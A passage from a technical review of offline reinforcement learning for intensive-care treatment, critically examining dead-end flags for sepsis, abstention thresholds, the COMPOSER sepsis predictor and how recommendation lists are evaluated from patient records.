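This requirement is weak because it lets a policy give 80% of patients a treatment that leads to a dead-end in one case out of five, even when another treatment is safe for everyone. For patients already in a dead-end, the limit for every treatment is 0%, which no policy can meet because giving no drug also counts as a treatment.

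### One score for deaths and one for recoveries

Nobody can count P_D in the records, because nobody knows which states are dead-ends. Fatemi and colleagues estimate the danger through two action values. The first, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting:

Q_D(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R_D(s′) + max Q_D(s′, a′)]

With exact values, −Q_D is the patient's chance of death after treatment a, given the best possible care from then on. It equals the danger in the security condition, P_D + F_D, plus a third term, M_D, the chance that the patient avoids a dead-end at this step but still dies later despite the best care. Since M_D can't be negative, −Q_D is at least as large as that danger. A policy therefore satisfies the condition if it chooses each treatment with a probability of at most 1 + Q_D(s, a), the patient's best chance of survival after that treatment.

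The second value, Q_R, uses a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else, so it is the highest achievable chance of recovery. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, this equals 1 minus the lowest achievable chance of death, and exact values would satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the second value is redundant when the first is exact. In practice, a separate neural network learns each value, and a flag requires both values to cross their thresholds. This guards against errors that only one network makes, but not against errors that come from the data, because both networks learn from the same patients.

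The system flags a treatment when both of its values are low enough. It flags a state when the median of each value over all 25 treatments is low enough, meaning at least half of the treatments look bad. In a true dead-end, all of them fail. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median because the highest of 25 estimates is often badly wrong.

### What the flags marked in MIMIC-III

The study used data from 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, 1,881 of whom died. It counted a patient as having died if death came within 48 hours of the last recorded observation. It divided the data into four-hour windows and treatments into the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

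Fatemi and colleagues set a red flag at −0.25 for Q_D and 0.75 for Q_R, and a looser yellow flag at −0.15 and 0.85. These values are not well-calibrated probabilities, although in theory a patient at the red threshold still has a 75% chance of survival, which is far from a dead-end. Training added extra copies of transitions that ended in death, which makes death look more likely, while overestimation pushes the values the other way. The team therefore chose the thresholds by how well they separated survivors from the rest. They did this using histograms of the test patients, so the results probably look somewhat better than they should.

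The table gives the share of patients with a red flag at different times before the end of their record.

| Hours before the end | Died: state flagged | Died: treatment flagged | Survived: state flagged | Survived: treatment flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
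| 4 | 22.0% | 20.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Red flags were rare in survivors. Even though survivors outnumber patients who died by more than nine to one, roughly nine in ten patients with a red state flag in the last 24 hours died. However, the system missed most deaths. Four hours before the end, 22.0% of the patients who died had a red state flag and 17.6% had a yellow one, so about 60% had neither.

The comparison is also easier than the one a doctor faces, because it is between patients who are hours from death and survivors who are hours from the end of their record. Many of those survivors have probably improved by then, and a doctor treating a patient doesn't know how many hours are left.

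Early flags were much less reliable. Fatemi and colleagues examined the period around the first flag, red or yellow, in test patients with at least 24 hours of records before it and 16 hours after it. Of these patients, 74 died and 77 survived. A survivor's flag may have been a false alarm, or good care may have saved the patient, and it's impossible to tell which from the records.

Twenty-four hours before death, the system flagged 12.2% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients, which means only that the treatments' estimated values were below the threshold. This figure corresponds to the best-known result, that 12% of these treatments reduced the patients' chances of survival, and MIT News also gave a figure of about 12%. Showing such harm requires comparing each treatment with the alternatives for the same patient. At the same hour, the median treatment was also below the threshold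 for 10.6% of these patients, so most of the flags probably reflect how ill the patients were. In the last 12 hours, the median treatment was below the threshold more often than the treatment given, so some patients were getting a treatment that looked better than the median.

### Deaths that the doctors expected

The patients' estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, when clinicians sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends, since the system rated several other treatments as safer. They add that survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure before the decline.

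It is at least as likely that the doctors saw the patients getting worse and responded. The sickest patients get the most treatment, and Liu and colleagues found that this biased learned policies against aggressive care. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls this the core problem of learning from such records. Looking for treatments to avoid doesn't solve it, because a system that learns which treatments precede death will tend to warn against whatever doctors do for dying patients.

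*medR* adds that a very ill patient may die despite the best care, and a robust one may survive poor care. A single death is therefore weak evidence against the treatment that preceded it. The method rewards signs that the patient is stabilising, and uses survival only to test whether that reward leads to good policies.

Decisions to stop treatment are a further complication. Fatemi and colleagues present the notes of three patients who died and interpret them as confirming that dead-ends exist. All three had a do-not-resuscitate order, and in each case the family or the doctors had discussed or chosen comfort care. For one patient, the system's estimate dropped suddenly between the fifth and sixth time steps. The nursing report from the sixth step already mentions low blood pressure after intubation and a possible move to comfort care that evening, so the staff would have learned little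 from the drop.

A death after doctors withdraw treatment doesn't show that the patient would have died under every treatment. The flags could also become self-fulfilling if a hospital used them, because a family might stop treatment after a red flag, and the patient's death would then appear to confirm the flag. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to deny treatment. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that more immediate and irreversible actions need more evidence, and withdrawing life support is among the least reversible decisions in medicine.

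The 48-hour limit creates the opposite problem, because a treatment that kills a patient two weeks later counts as harmless. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) suggest, based on their work on pain treatment, that counting outcomes after discharge could be critical for learning safer policies.

### Flagging on the bad tail

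Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the 2021 method uses only average outcomes and so can underestimate risk. Their system, DistDeD, predicts a distribution of outcomes for each treatment and bases its flags on the worst part of that distribution. It draws 1,000 values from the distribution, sorts them and averages the lowest fraction α, so at α = 0.1 it averages the worst 100. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and a smaller α makes the system more cautious. Like the 2021 method, DistDeD uses the median over treatments to decide whether to flag a state.

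The outcome here is unusually simple, though. Without discounting, the death score of a stay can only be −1 or 0. If the chance of death is p, the average of the worst share α is therefore

CVaR = −min(1, p / α)

This depends only on p, the chance of death, so with exact predictions the distribution gives no information beyond the average. Killian and colleagues flag a state when the CVaR is at or below −0.5 and its counterpart for recoveries is at or below 0.5. Both conditions are equivalent to p ≥ α/2, which is a 5% chance of death at α = 0.1. Lowering α has the same effect as lowering the threshold on p.

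They trained and tested both methods on hourly decisions for 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, 836 of whom died. The table shows how many test patients each method flagged at any point in their stay. The last column is calculated from the 167 deaths and about 1,070 survivors in the test group.

| Method | Flagged among those who died | Flagged among survivors | Share of flagged patients who died |
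|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, yellow threshold | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

At the most cautious setting, DistDeD flagged four out of five survivors. About 16% of flagged patients died, compared with 13.5% of the whole test group, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from a flag.

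Killian and colleagues report that DistDeD warned 10 hours earlier on average than the 2021 method. But they used a threshold of −0.15 for the 2021 method and −0.5 for DistDeD's worst share α of outcomes, which is a looser standard whenever α is below 0.3. DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier, by a similar amount, so much of the extra time may come from raising more flags. Its outputs also aren't reliable probabilities. At α = 1, DistDeD should flag only patients with at least a 50% chance of death, yet it flagged more patients than the older method did at a nominal 15%.

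A fairer comparison is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a method separates the two groups over all thresholds. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose from 0.66 for the 2021 method to 0.79 for DistDeD. The claim that detection rose by 20% refers to this increase, not to 20% more deaths being caught. Most of the gain didn't require distributions. DistDeD also includes a penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments missing from the data, and adding that penalty to the 2021 method raised its AUC to 0.77.

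### Five treatments and no flag

In the invented table, a flag at 50% estimated mortality excludes no treatments. The highest estimate is 30%, for C, so all five remain available. The security condition does not change this. Under it, clinicians could give A to up to 80% of patients and B to up to 78%, but they actually gave them to 49% and 37%. E has no limit because none of the three patients who received it died.

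Because 700 patients received A or B, the absence of a flag is good evidence that neither treatment kills half of the patients who receive it. The evidence is much weaker for D and E. If every survival rate was equally likely before any data were collected, there is still a 9% chance that D kills at least half of its patients and a 6% chance that E does.

A treatment without a flag is not necessarily a good choice. C has no flag, although an estimated ten more patients in every hundred die on it than on A. The threshold applies to each treatment separately, whereas a rule based on value margins would compare C with the best alternative and drop it. For a very ill patient, even the best treatment can get a flag. If 60% of such patients die on it and more die on every other treatment, all the treatments get a flag, and the doctor still has to give one.

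Even at the stricter yellow threshold of 15%, the system would flag A, B, C and D but not E. DistDeD at α = 0.1 would do the same if its predictions matched the table. A doctor who chose the only treatment without a warning would then choose E, which has data from three patients.

### Does avoidance need less data?

Fatemi and colleagues argue mathematically that learning what to avoid is easier than learning what is best. From a dead-end, a patient can only move to another dead-end or die. The values of dead-ends therefore depend only on one another, and the system can learn them without knowing which treatment works best in other states. They prove that the security condition still holds when the values of other states are inaccurate, as long as the values for dead-ends are exact and no other error makes a treatment look too safe.

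The second condition is hard to meet, because Q_D contains the same maximum over later treatments as an ordinary action value. Suppose an earlier treatment always leads to the state in the invented table. E's estimated mortality is zero, so the maximum there is zero, and the earlier treatment looks free of risk although 22% of the patients in that state died. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that overestimation reduces false alarms and increases missed dangers. They also say that their networks are probably still extrapolating, despite the use of the median. With 25 treatments, the median value may itself belong to a treatment that hardly anyone in that state received.

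A method can instead assume the worst about untried treatments. If all values start at −1, the guarantee holds for a model that stores each pair of state and treatment separately, but every pair that never occurs in the records looks like a dead-end. DistDeD's penalty is a milder version of this, and its weight has to be small. Killian and colleagues used 0.035, and above 0.2 DistDeD did worse than the 2021 method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) describes a similar error outside medicine, in an earlier method that treats some safe states as dead-ends because it has explored them too little. A clinician who sees a warning from a method that assumes the worst can't tell whether the treatment is harmful or merely rare.

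Rare treatments can also look harmful by chance. Suppose three patients in the invented table had received a sixth treatment that was no worse than average. There is a 12% chance that at least two of them would die, and a 50% death-rate threshold would then flag the treatment as harmful. Such a false warning changes little because clinicians hardly ever use the treatment anyway, while a false recommendation of E could change the treatment of every patient in that state. This difference is the best argument for only warning against treatments, though it fails for the unusual patient who needs the rare one.

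The definition of a dead-end is even more demanding, because it covers every possible treatment. If 40 patients in some state each received one of the same three treatments and all died, the records contain nothing about the other 22 treatments in that state.

The results with less data don't support the claim that avoidance works well when records are scarce. Killian and colleagues retrained both methods on a tenth of their training data, which left about 460 patients and 60 deaths. The AUC of the 2021 method fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, and DistDeD's fell to 0.68.

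Both studies mainly tested whether flags predict death, not whether avoiding a flagged treatment would help. Neither estimated how many patients would have lived if their doctors had followed the warnings. Killian and colleagues focused on flagging states and made no causal claims about treatments. Fatemi and colleagues had no clinicians review the treatments their system advised against, and they did not test the system on another hospital's records.

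## How thresholds are set, and how many recommendations they cost

Every method described so far requires someone to choose a number, such as a margin, a confidence level or the penalty for deferring. That choice determines how often clinicians get useful advice and how often the advice is wrong.

### Errors against answers

Sawarni and colleagues trace the study of this trade-off to a 1970 paper by Chow on classification. Suppose a system diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and can estimate its chance of being wrong about each. The chance is 2% for 50 patients, 10% for 30 and 40% for the last 20. The system answers the easiest cases first. The last column counts each abstention as a fifth of an error.

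| Patients answered | Expected errors | Error rate among those answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 12 |
| 80 | 4 | 5% | 8 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 11 |

Plotting the error rate against the share of cases answered gives the error-coverage curve. A designer can't choose a threshold from the curve alone, because the error rate keeps falling as the system answers fewer patients. Chow's rule also penalizes abstaining. If the penalty for an error is 1, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for abstaining. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, it abstains on the last 20 patients, which gives the lowest total penalty in the table. With a penalty of 0.05, it would answer only the first 50. When there are two possible diagnoses, a guess is wrong half the time, so the system should always answer if the abstention penalty is above 0.5.

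Applying the rule to treatments is harder because the records don't show which treatment was right, so researchers have to use estimated outcomes instead of counting errors. The value to assign to abstaining is also uncertain, because it depends on how well the clinician does without advice. Sawarni and colleagues assign this value as a bonus for abstaining, but the designer has to make up its size.

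### COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor that can answer "indeterminate"

Sepsis predictions are easier to check than treatment recommendations, because the records eventually show who developed sepsis. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates hourly a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next 4 to 48 hours. If the patient's data are too unlike the data it was trained on, it outputs "indeterminate" instead of a risk score. The study covers 515,720 patients in intensive care and emergency departments at two American hospital systems.

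COMPOSER compares each new hourly record with two reference groups from the training data, one septic and one non-septic. A record fails the comparison with a group if at most 5% of the group's members are as unusual as it is. COMPOSER labels a record indeterminate if it fails both comparisons.

COMPOSER rejected between 14% and 25% of records, depending on the hospital and the unit, even though a 5% threshold suggests a rate of about 5% at most. The likely reason is that the reference groups were selected using limits on missing measurements and prediction error, rather than sampled at random. Ordinary records with many gaps may therefore look unusual. Shashikumar and colleagues tried different limits and kept those with the best F2 score, which combines the share of sepsis cases found with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to the first.

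Overall, about 20% of the non-septic records and 8% of the septic ones were indeterminate. In a typical cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic records marked indeterminate.

The benefit is harder to judge. In intensive care at the second hospital system, COMPOSER had 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary neural network (0.043 against 0.296), but the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both figures counted the same alarms, correct alarms would have fallen by about 84%, which doesn't fit the reported sensitivity of 79%, so the two measures probably count alarms differently. The accuracy figures cover about 4.9 million hourly records, while the study mentions more than 6 million. The gap is about the size of the indeterminate group, so the accuracy figures may apply only to the records that COMPOSER didn't label indeterminate.

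Two emergency departments in San Diego later began using COMPOSER, with alerts sent to nurses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared outcomes before and after COMPOSER's introduction in 6,217 septic patients over 28 months. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports an associated 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. The before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes during those months, and it tested the alarms and the abstentions together. The abstention rates above come from patient records of 2014 to 2020, so they don't show how often COMPOSER abstained once nurses were using it.

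Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score. When the risk score falls in a range where alarms are rarely correct, the later system uses a language model to assess 19 possible conditions rather than abstaining immediately.

### The thresholds side by side

The table converts deferral rates into recommendation coverage, the share of decisions for which the system recommends fewer than all the available actions.

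| Method | Threshold | Who chooses it, and how | Reported coverage or list size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Margin ζ = 0.05 | Designer, as an acceptable loss | More than one treatment in 50% of states | 20,940 sepsis patients |
| Liu and colleagues | 99% confidence | Designer, by convention | Rejects 69.9% of clinicians' actions | 21,189 intensive-care stays |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | Weight λ of the uncertainty penalty | User | Always ranks the treatments | Sepsis records |
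| Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, greatest lower bound | α = 0.1 | Designer, by convention | Recommends for 85% of patients | 6,679 trauma patients |
| Same study, conformal | α = 0.1 and share r of random labels | Designer, by estimated value | 1.49 to 1.63 of 4 treatments, with a strong policy | Simulated patients |
| Eghbali and colleagues | 85% level | Designer, by results | Always one ventilator setting | 29,270 ventilated patients |
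| Joshi and colleagues | Cost c and probability τ | Medical experts in principle, tuning in the tests | Recommends on 49% to 66% of decisions | Artificial problem, diabetes simulator, HIV |
| Sonabend-W and colleagues | α from 0.01 to 0.1 | Designer, by convention | Always one treatment | 12,991 sepsis stays |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Bonus p | Designer | Depends on p | Theory and synthetic data |
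| Ghoummaid and Shalit | Limit Λ on hidden confounding | Designer, by a guess or a target rate | Depends on Λ | Synthetic and partly synthetic data |
| Fatemi and colleagues | −0.25 for deaths, 0.75 for recoveries | Designer, from test patients | Four hours before the end, red-flags 22.0% of those who died and 0.3% of survivors | 2,942 test patients with sepsis |
| Killian and colleagues | Worst share α of outcomes, 0.05 to 1 | Designer | Flags 16% to 80% of survivors | 6,188 sepsis patients |
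| Shashikumar and colleagues | ε = 0.05 and two reference groups | Designer, by F2 score | Answers 75% to 86% of hourly records | 515,720 hospital patients |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the studies count different things. Tang and colleagues count states, while others count patients, decisions or hours. A state may contain a handful of decisions or thousands, so half of the states could contain far more or far less than half of the decisions. The figures also depend on the number of treatments. A system that only chooses whether to transfuse either names one option or abstains, while a system with 25 treatments can list ten and still count as having made a recommendation.

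The table gives direct measures of recommendation coverage only for HIV, diabetes, trauma, the artificial problem and COMPOSER's predictions, and none of these concerns treatment in intensive care. Tang and colleagues report no coverage figure, and the 69.9% from Liu and colleagues is how often their test rejected a doctor's decision. Several of the other systems have full coverage by design because they always recommend something. For the fertility data, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues say that most patients had several doses on their lists, which is too vague to compare with the other figures.

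Few of the thresholds come from a clinical judgement about harm, as Chow's rule would require. Tang and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 0.1 and discussed 0.05 as an illustration. The confidence levels are the round numbers conventional in statistics, and nobody derived them from how much a missed recommendation harms a patient.

### Transfusion after trauma

The clearest deferral figure from real emergency patients comes from the trauma study by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues. They trained a system on 32,480 accident records to recommend for or against transfusion. Each record included 31 characteristics of the patient and the accident, whether the patient received a massive transfusion, and whether the patient survived the first 24 hours and the first 28 days.

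The researchers used half of the records to learn the policies, 30% to fit the models needed for evaluation, and the remaining 20%, about 6,500 patients, to compare six candidate policies. Two candidates used the greatest-lower-bound rule, one with a linear model and one with a forest model, and the other four used the conformal method with different shares of random labels. All six had similar estimated values, close to the clinicians' own. They picked the linear version of the greatest-lower-bound rule and applied it to 6,679 new patients. It deferred on 15% of them, about 1,000 people, and made a single recommendation for the rest.

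The new patients' records contained neither treatments nor outcomes, so they can show how often the system defers but not whether its recommendations were good.

For the other 85%, the intervals for the two options did not overlap, so the model predicted a clear difference in survival. If clinicians already achieve about the same results, the simplest explanation is that they already choose the option the model recommends for most of these patients. Many accident victims aren't bleeding heavily, for example, and a doctor needs no help to decide against a massive transfusion for them, so high coverage is of little use if it consists of such easy cases.

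Hidden confounding could also make coverage too high. If the 31 characteristics don't fully capture how heavily a patient is bleeding, transfusion looks harmful, and the model may assign high confidence to a difference that isn't there. More data would then only reduce deferrals further.

### Valuing a list when nobody knows what the clinician will pick

The value of a list depends on which of its treatments the clinician picks. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues describe the pick with a choice function, a rule that gives each listed treatment a probability. The true rule is unknown until clinicians use the lists, so researchers substitute one of three assumptions:

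- A random pick gives every listed treatment the same chance.
- A pick by past practice keeps the proportions in which clinicians used the listed treatments before. If they gave A to 400 patients and B to 300, they pick A from the list of A and B 57% of the time.
- The worst pick, which Tang and colleagues assume when they build their lists, always takes the listed treatment with the lowest value.

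A guideline can supply a rule of its own, such as taking the lowest listed dose in the fertility study. For the invented five-action table, the three general assumptions give these values:

| List | Random pick | Past practice | Worst pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| A, B, D | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| All five | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The assumption about how a treatment is picked hardly affects the value of the list of A and B, but it greatly affects the value of the full list. A random pick gives the full list the highest value of all, because E's perfect record, from three patients, makes up a fifth of the average. A random pick gives a lower bound only if the treatments' true values are used, and the bound fails when the estimates for rare treatments are too high.

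Weighting the options by past practice avoids this problem because E gets only 0.4% of the weight, but it requires assuming that clinicians had no special reason to give the treatments missing from the list. Assuming that the clinician picks the worst option on the list is the most cautious approach, and it becomes more pessimistic as the list gets longer.

In the first simulation by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, the long lists from the forest model had a value of 1.51 when treatments were picked from them at random and 1.96 when they were picked according to past practice, while the strong single-treatment policy reached 2.29. The much shorter conformal lists from the strong policy had a value of 2.28 under both assumptions. A wide gap between the two values therefore suggests that the lists contain poor options.

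### The doubly robust estimator

The table above uses the survival rates as they stand. With real patients, who differ in many ways, researchers need a model, and the model may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and then corrects them with the patients who happened to receive a listed treatment. For a pick by past practice, the estimated value of the lists is the average over all patients i of

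m̂(xᵢ) + [ 1 if aᵢ is on the list, otherwise 0 ] / ĝ(xᵢ) × (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the patient's condition, aᵢ the treatment given and yᵢ the outcome. The model m̂ predicts the average outcome of patients like this one who receive a listed treatment, and the model ĝ gives the probability that clinicians choose one. Dividing by ĝ makes each patient who received a listed treatment represent similar patients who did not.

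Suppose the list is A and B and the model wrongly predicts 85% survival. Of the 700 patients who received A or B, 554 survived, or 79.1%, which is 5.9 points below the prediction. The correction subtracts those 5.9 points from the prediction, giving the correct 79.1%.

In a large sample, the estimate is accurate if either model is correct. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested this on simulated patients by hiding a measurement from one model at a time, and the estimates stayed close to the truth. The method does not protect against hidden confounding, because information missing from the records is missing from both models.

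Long lists are easier to evaluate than short ones because more patients received one of the listed treatments. If the list contains only E, each of the three patients counts about 270 times, and one death would cut the estimate from 1.00 to 0.67.

### How many patients an estimate rests on

A patient's weight over a whole stay is the product of the ratios for each decision, where each ratio is the policy's probability of the treatment given divided by the clinicians' probability. If a stay had 18 decisions, all like the one in the invented table, and the policy recommended only A, about three patients in a million would match it at every step, and all the others would have a weight of zero. If the policy recommended both A and B, 7% would match at every step.

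The usual measure of how much information survives the weighting is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of patient i. A hundred patients with equal weights give 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, the result is about 4, because that one patient dominates the average.

To avoid weights of zero, researchers soften the policy before they evaluate it. Tang and colleagues spread 99% of the probability over the listed treatments and leave 1% for the rest. Sun and Tang follow their policy's recommendation with 90% probability and the clinicians' habits with 10%. Softening keeps more patients in the calculation, but it means researchers evaluate a slightly different policy. With Tang and colleagues' 1% at each step, about one 18-step stay in six would include a treatment from outside the lists. With Sun and Tang's 10%, 85% of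 such stays would include at least one step that follows the clinicians' habits.

Softening also makes it easy to overstate the evidence. Tang and colleagues report an effective sample size of 2,801 out of 4,189 test patients, but they count usable stays instead of using the formula above. A usable stay can have almost no weight. For example, if clinicians gave an unlisted treatment 10% of the time and the softened policy gives it 0.05% of the time, that one decision divides the patient's weight by 200.

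Sun and Tang used the formula for one policy with four-hour steps and got an effective sample size of 162 from a test group of about 2,760 stays. Since 5.9% of their patients died, 162 patients correspond to roughly ten deaths. The policy's estimated survival was 94.9%, with an interval from 92.5% to 96.7%. The clinicians' survival rate of 94.1% falls within that interval, so the data don't show a clear difference between the two.

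Sun and Tang also found that estimated survival came close to 100% when the effective sample was very small. Nearly everyone in the data survived, so if three patients carry most of the weight, there is about an 83% chance that all three survived. A researcher who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one that almost no patient's treatment resembles. To prevent this, they set a minimum effective sample size for each step length. They acknowledge that they chose the minimums by hand and warn that this could bias the results.

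### A policy that always defers

A system that defers on every patient leaves the clinicians to do what they did before, so its value equals theirs. In the invented table that is 633 out of 811, or 0.78. The doubly robust formula gives the same result however bad the model is, because ĝ is 1 when every treatment is on the list, and the model's predictions then cancel out.

In two of the four problems tested by Joshi and colleagues, one version of their method deferred on every decision. It scored 5.59 where the expert alone scored 5.49, and 34.33 where the expert scored 34.24. Someone who saw only these scores could conclude that the method was as good as an expert, although it never gave advice in either problem.

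Partial deferral hides poor advice in the same way. A policy that always recommends C has a value of 0.70. If it defers on a random 90% of patients, its value rises to 0.77, close to the clinicians' 0.78, because fewer patients are exposed to the same bad advice.

A fair test compares a deferral rule with handing over the same share of patients at random. The value of a random handover lies on a straight line between the value of the policy alone and that of the clinician alone. This is how the main method of Joshi and colleagues compares:

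| Problem | Share deferred | Random handover | Expert alone | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 51% | 1.9 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Diabetes | 40% | 21.5 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| HIV, case 1 | 34% | 8.7 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| HIV, case 2 | 46% | 4.4 | 5.6 | 8.8 |

All four values are far above what a random handover would give, so the method picks out decisions that the policy would get wrong. In the first HIV case, the earlier method for single decisions reached 3.3 with 40% deferral, where a random handover would have given 9.2. Joshi and colleagues also plot value against deferral frequency over a range of costs, as more papers should. This plot is the treatment counterpart of the error-coverage curve.

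Beating a random handover still doesn't show that patients gain from the system. If clinicians treat the deferred patients as before, those patients add nothing to the benefit, so

total gain = share answered × average gain among those answered

In the trauma study, the total gain was close to zero even though the system made recommendations for 85% of the new patients. If it made recommendations for a similar share of the patients used for evaluation, the average gain among those who got one must also have been close to zero.

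If we assume that treatments are picked at random from the recommended list, a system can score higher than the clinicians even when it rules nothing out. In the invented table, the full list of five treatments has a value of 0.81 under that assumption, three points above what the clinicians achieved with the same treatments.

### Choosing the threshold on the data that judge it

Joshi and colleagues report each method at its best setting, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues chose among their six candidates using the same patients whose outcomes gave the estimated values. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If six methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would be too high by about 1.3 standard errors on average. The six trauma candidates learned from the same records, so the overestimate is probably smaller. It also matters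 less in this study because the researchers claim no advantage over clinicians.

The remedy is to fix the threshold on one set of patients and report results on another, as Sun and Tang did. Every shortlisted policy of their more stable type had a higher estimated value than the clinicians on the data used to choose policies, but 6 of the 16 chosen policies had a lower one on fresh test data.

Shashikumar and colleagues set their alarm thresholds to catch 80% of septic hours at the first hospital system, then applied the same thresholds elsewhere. The thresholds caught 79% in the second system's intensive-care units but only 71% in its emergency departments. Even a properly chosen threshold can perform differently in another hospital, so a hospital that adopts a system would have to check the abstention rate on its own patients.

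### Same records, different design

A threshold usually lowers the estimated value by a few percent, and other design choices can change the estimate by more. For a 5% margin, Tang and colleagues' two estimators gave reductions of 2.7% and 8.0%.

Sun and Tang varied the length of the time step while keeping the patients the same. Policies learned with one-hour steps had estimated values of 95.8, 93.5, 94.9 and 94.1 when the evaluation data used steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The clinicians' value was 94.1, so whether the policies appeared better or worse than clinicians depended on the evaluation step. The estimates also depended on how the learning algorithm modelled the clinicians' behaviour. With eight-hour policies and two-hour evaluation data, one model led to an estimate of 91.8 and the other to 96.9, but the higher estimate had an effective sample size of only 2.2 patients.

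The choice of reward has a similar influence. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares policies from seven versions of the reward. Their doubly robust values ranged from −0.18 to 0.23, compared with −0.03 for the clinicians. Their estimated mortality ranged from 17.2% to 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. One version produced the worst policy when used alone and the best when combined with another. Since estimated mortality varies by about six percentage points between reasonable reward designs, a one-point difference between two margins is unconvincing unless it appears under several of those designs.

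### What a paper would have to report

Nobody can yet say how many useful recommendations a given threshold costs in intensive care. A paper that wanted to settle the question would need to report:

- recommendation coverage as a share of decisions and of patients, with the distribution of list lengths, over a range of thresholds
- estimated outcomes for the answered and the deferred decisions separately, next to what clinicians achieved in each group
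- the value of the lists under a random pick, past practice and the worst pick
- the results of always deferring and of deferring at random at the same rate
- the effective sample size by the formula, with the amount of softening
- how the researchers fixed the threshold, and on which patients

Most of this needs no new data, because the researchers already have the records and the fitted models. Precise estimates are harder to get. Sun and Tang's effective sample of 162 patients gave an uncertainty of about two percentage points in either direction. Reducing that to half a point would take an effective sample sixteen times as large, or about 2,600 patients, which is nearly the actual number of patients in their whole test group.

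## Whether the system falls silent on poorly represented patients

The transfusion system for trauma deferred on 15% of new patients. That is reassuring only if the 15% includes the patients the records cover least. Suppose a tenth of all patients are poorly represented. A system would defer on 15% of patients overall if it deferred on 60% of this group and 10% of everyone else, but also if it deferred on only 5% of this group and about 16% of everyone else.

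### Three kinds of rarity

The records can be thin in different ways:

- A rare condition. Few patients in the records had measurements like this patient's, so every treatment is close to a guess.
- A rare treatment for a common condition. Treatment E in the invented table is an example.
- A small demographic or diagnostic group. Its members look ordinary to the model but respond differently to treatment.

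A method can find rare treatments by counting how often each was given, but to find a patient with a rare condition it must measure how much that patient differs from all the others, which few of the methods do. Members of a small group are the hardest to detect because they look like the other patients in their state.

Suppose a state contains 1,000 patients, 950 mildly ill and 50 severely ill, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. Assume the survival rates below are the true ones.

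| Patients | Low dose: survivors / patients | High dose: survivors / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 855 / 900 (95%) | 47 / 50 (94%) |
| Severely ill | 4 / 10 (40%) | 24 / 40 (60%) |
| All | 859 / 910 (94%) | 71 / 90 (79%) |

Severely ill patients do much better on the high dose, but the model is given only the last row of the table, where the low dose looks better by more than 15 percentage points. The 95% intervals for the two doses don't overlap (0.93 to 0.96 for the low dose, 0.69 to 0.86 for the high dose), so the greatest-lower-bound rule would drop the high dose. A deferral rule wouldn't defer either, unless it allowed for hidden confounding and the designer had set a large enough limit on how strong that confounding could be.

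### Unusual patients in ordinary states

Clustering often groups patients who have rare conditions with more common cases before the system applies any rule for abstaining. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering assigns an outlier to the closest state, even if most patients in that state are very different. Their 200 states average about 1,700 recorded decisions each, so advice for the outlier looks well supported. They also note that their clustering algorithm makes states of roughly equal size. The number of patients in a state is therefore a poor guide to whether a condition is rare.

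Clustering keeps a rare condition distinct only if enough patients have it to form a separate state. Otherwise, no margin, test or deferral threshold can recover the distinction, because each uses only the state, not the original measurements.

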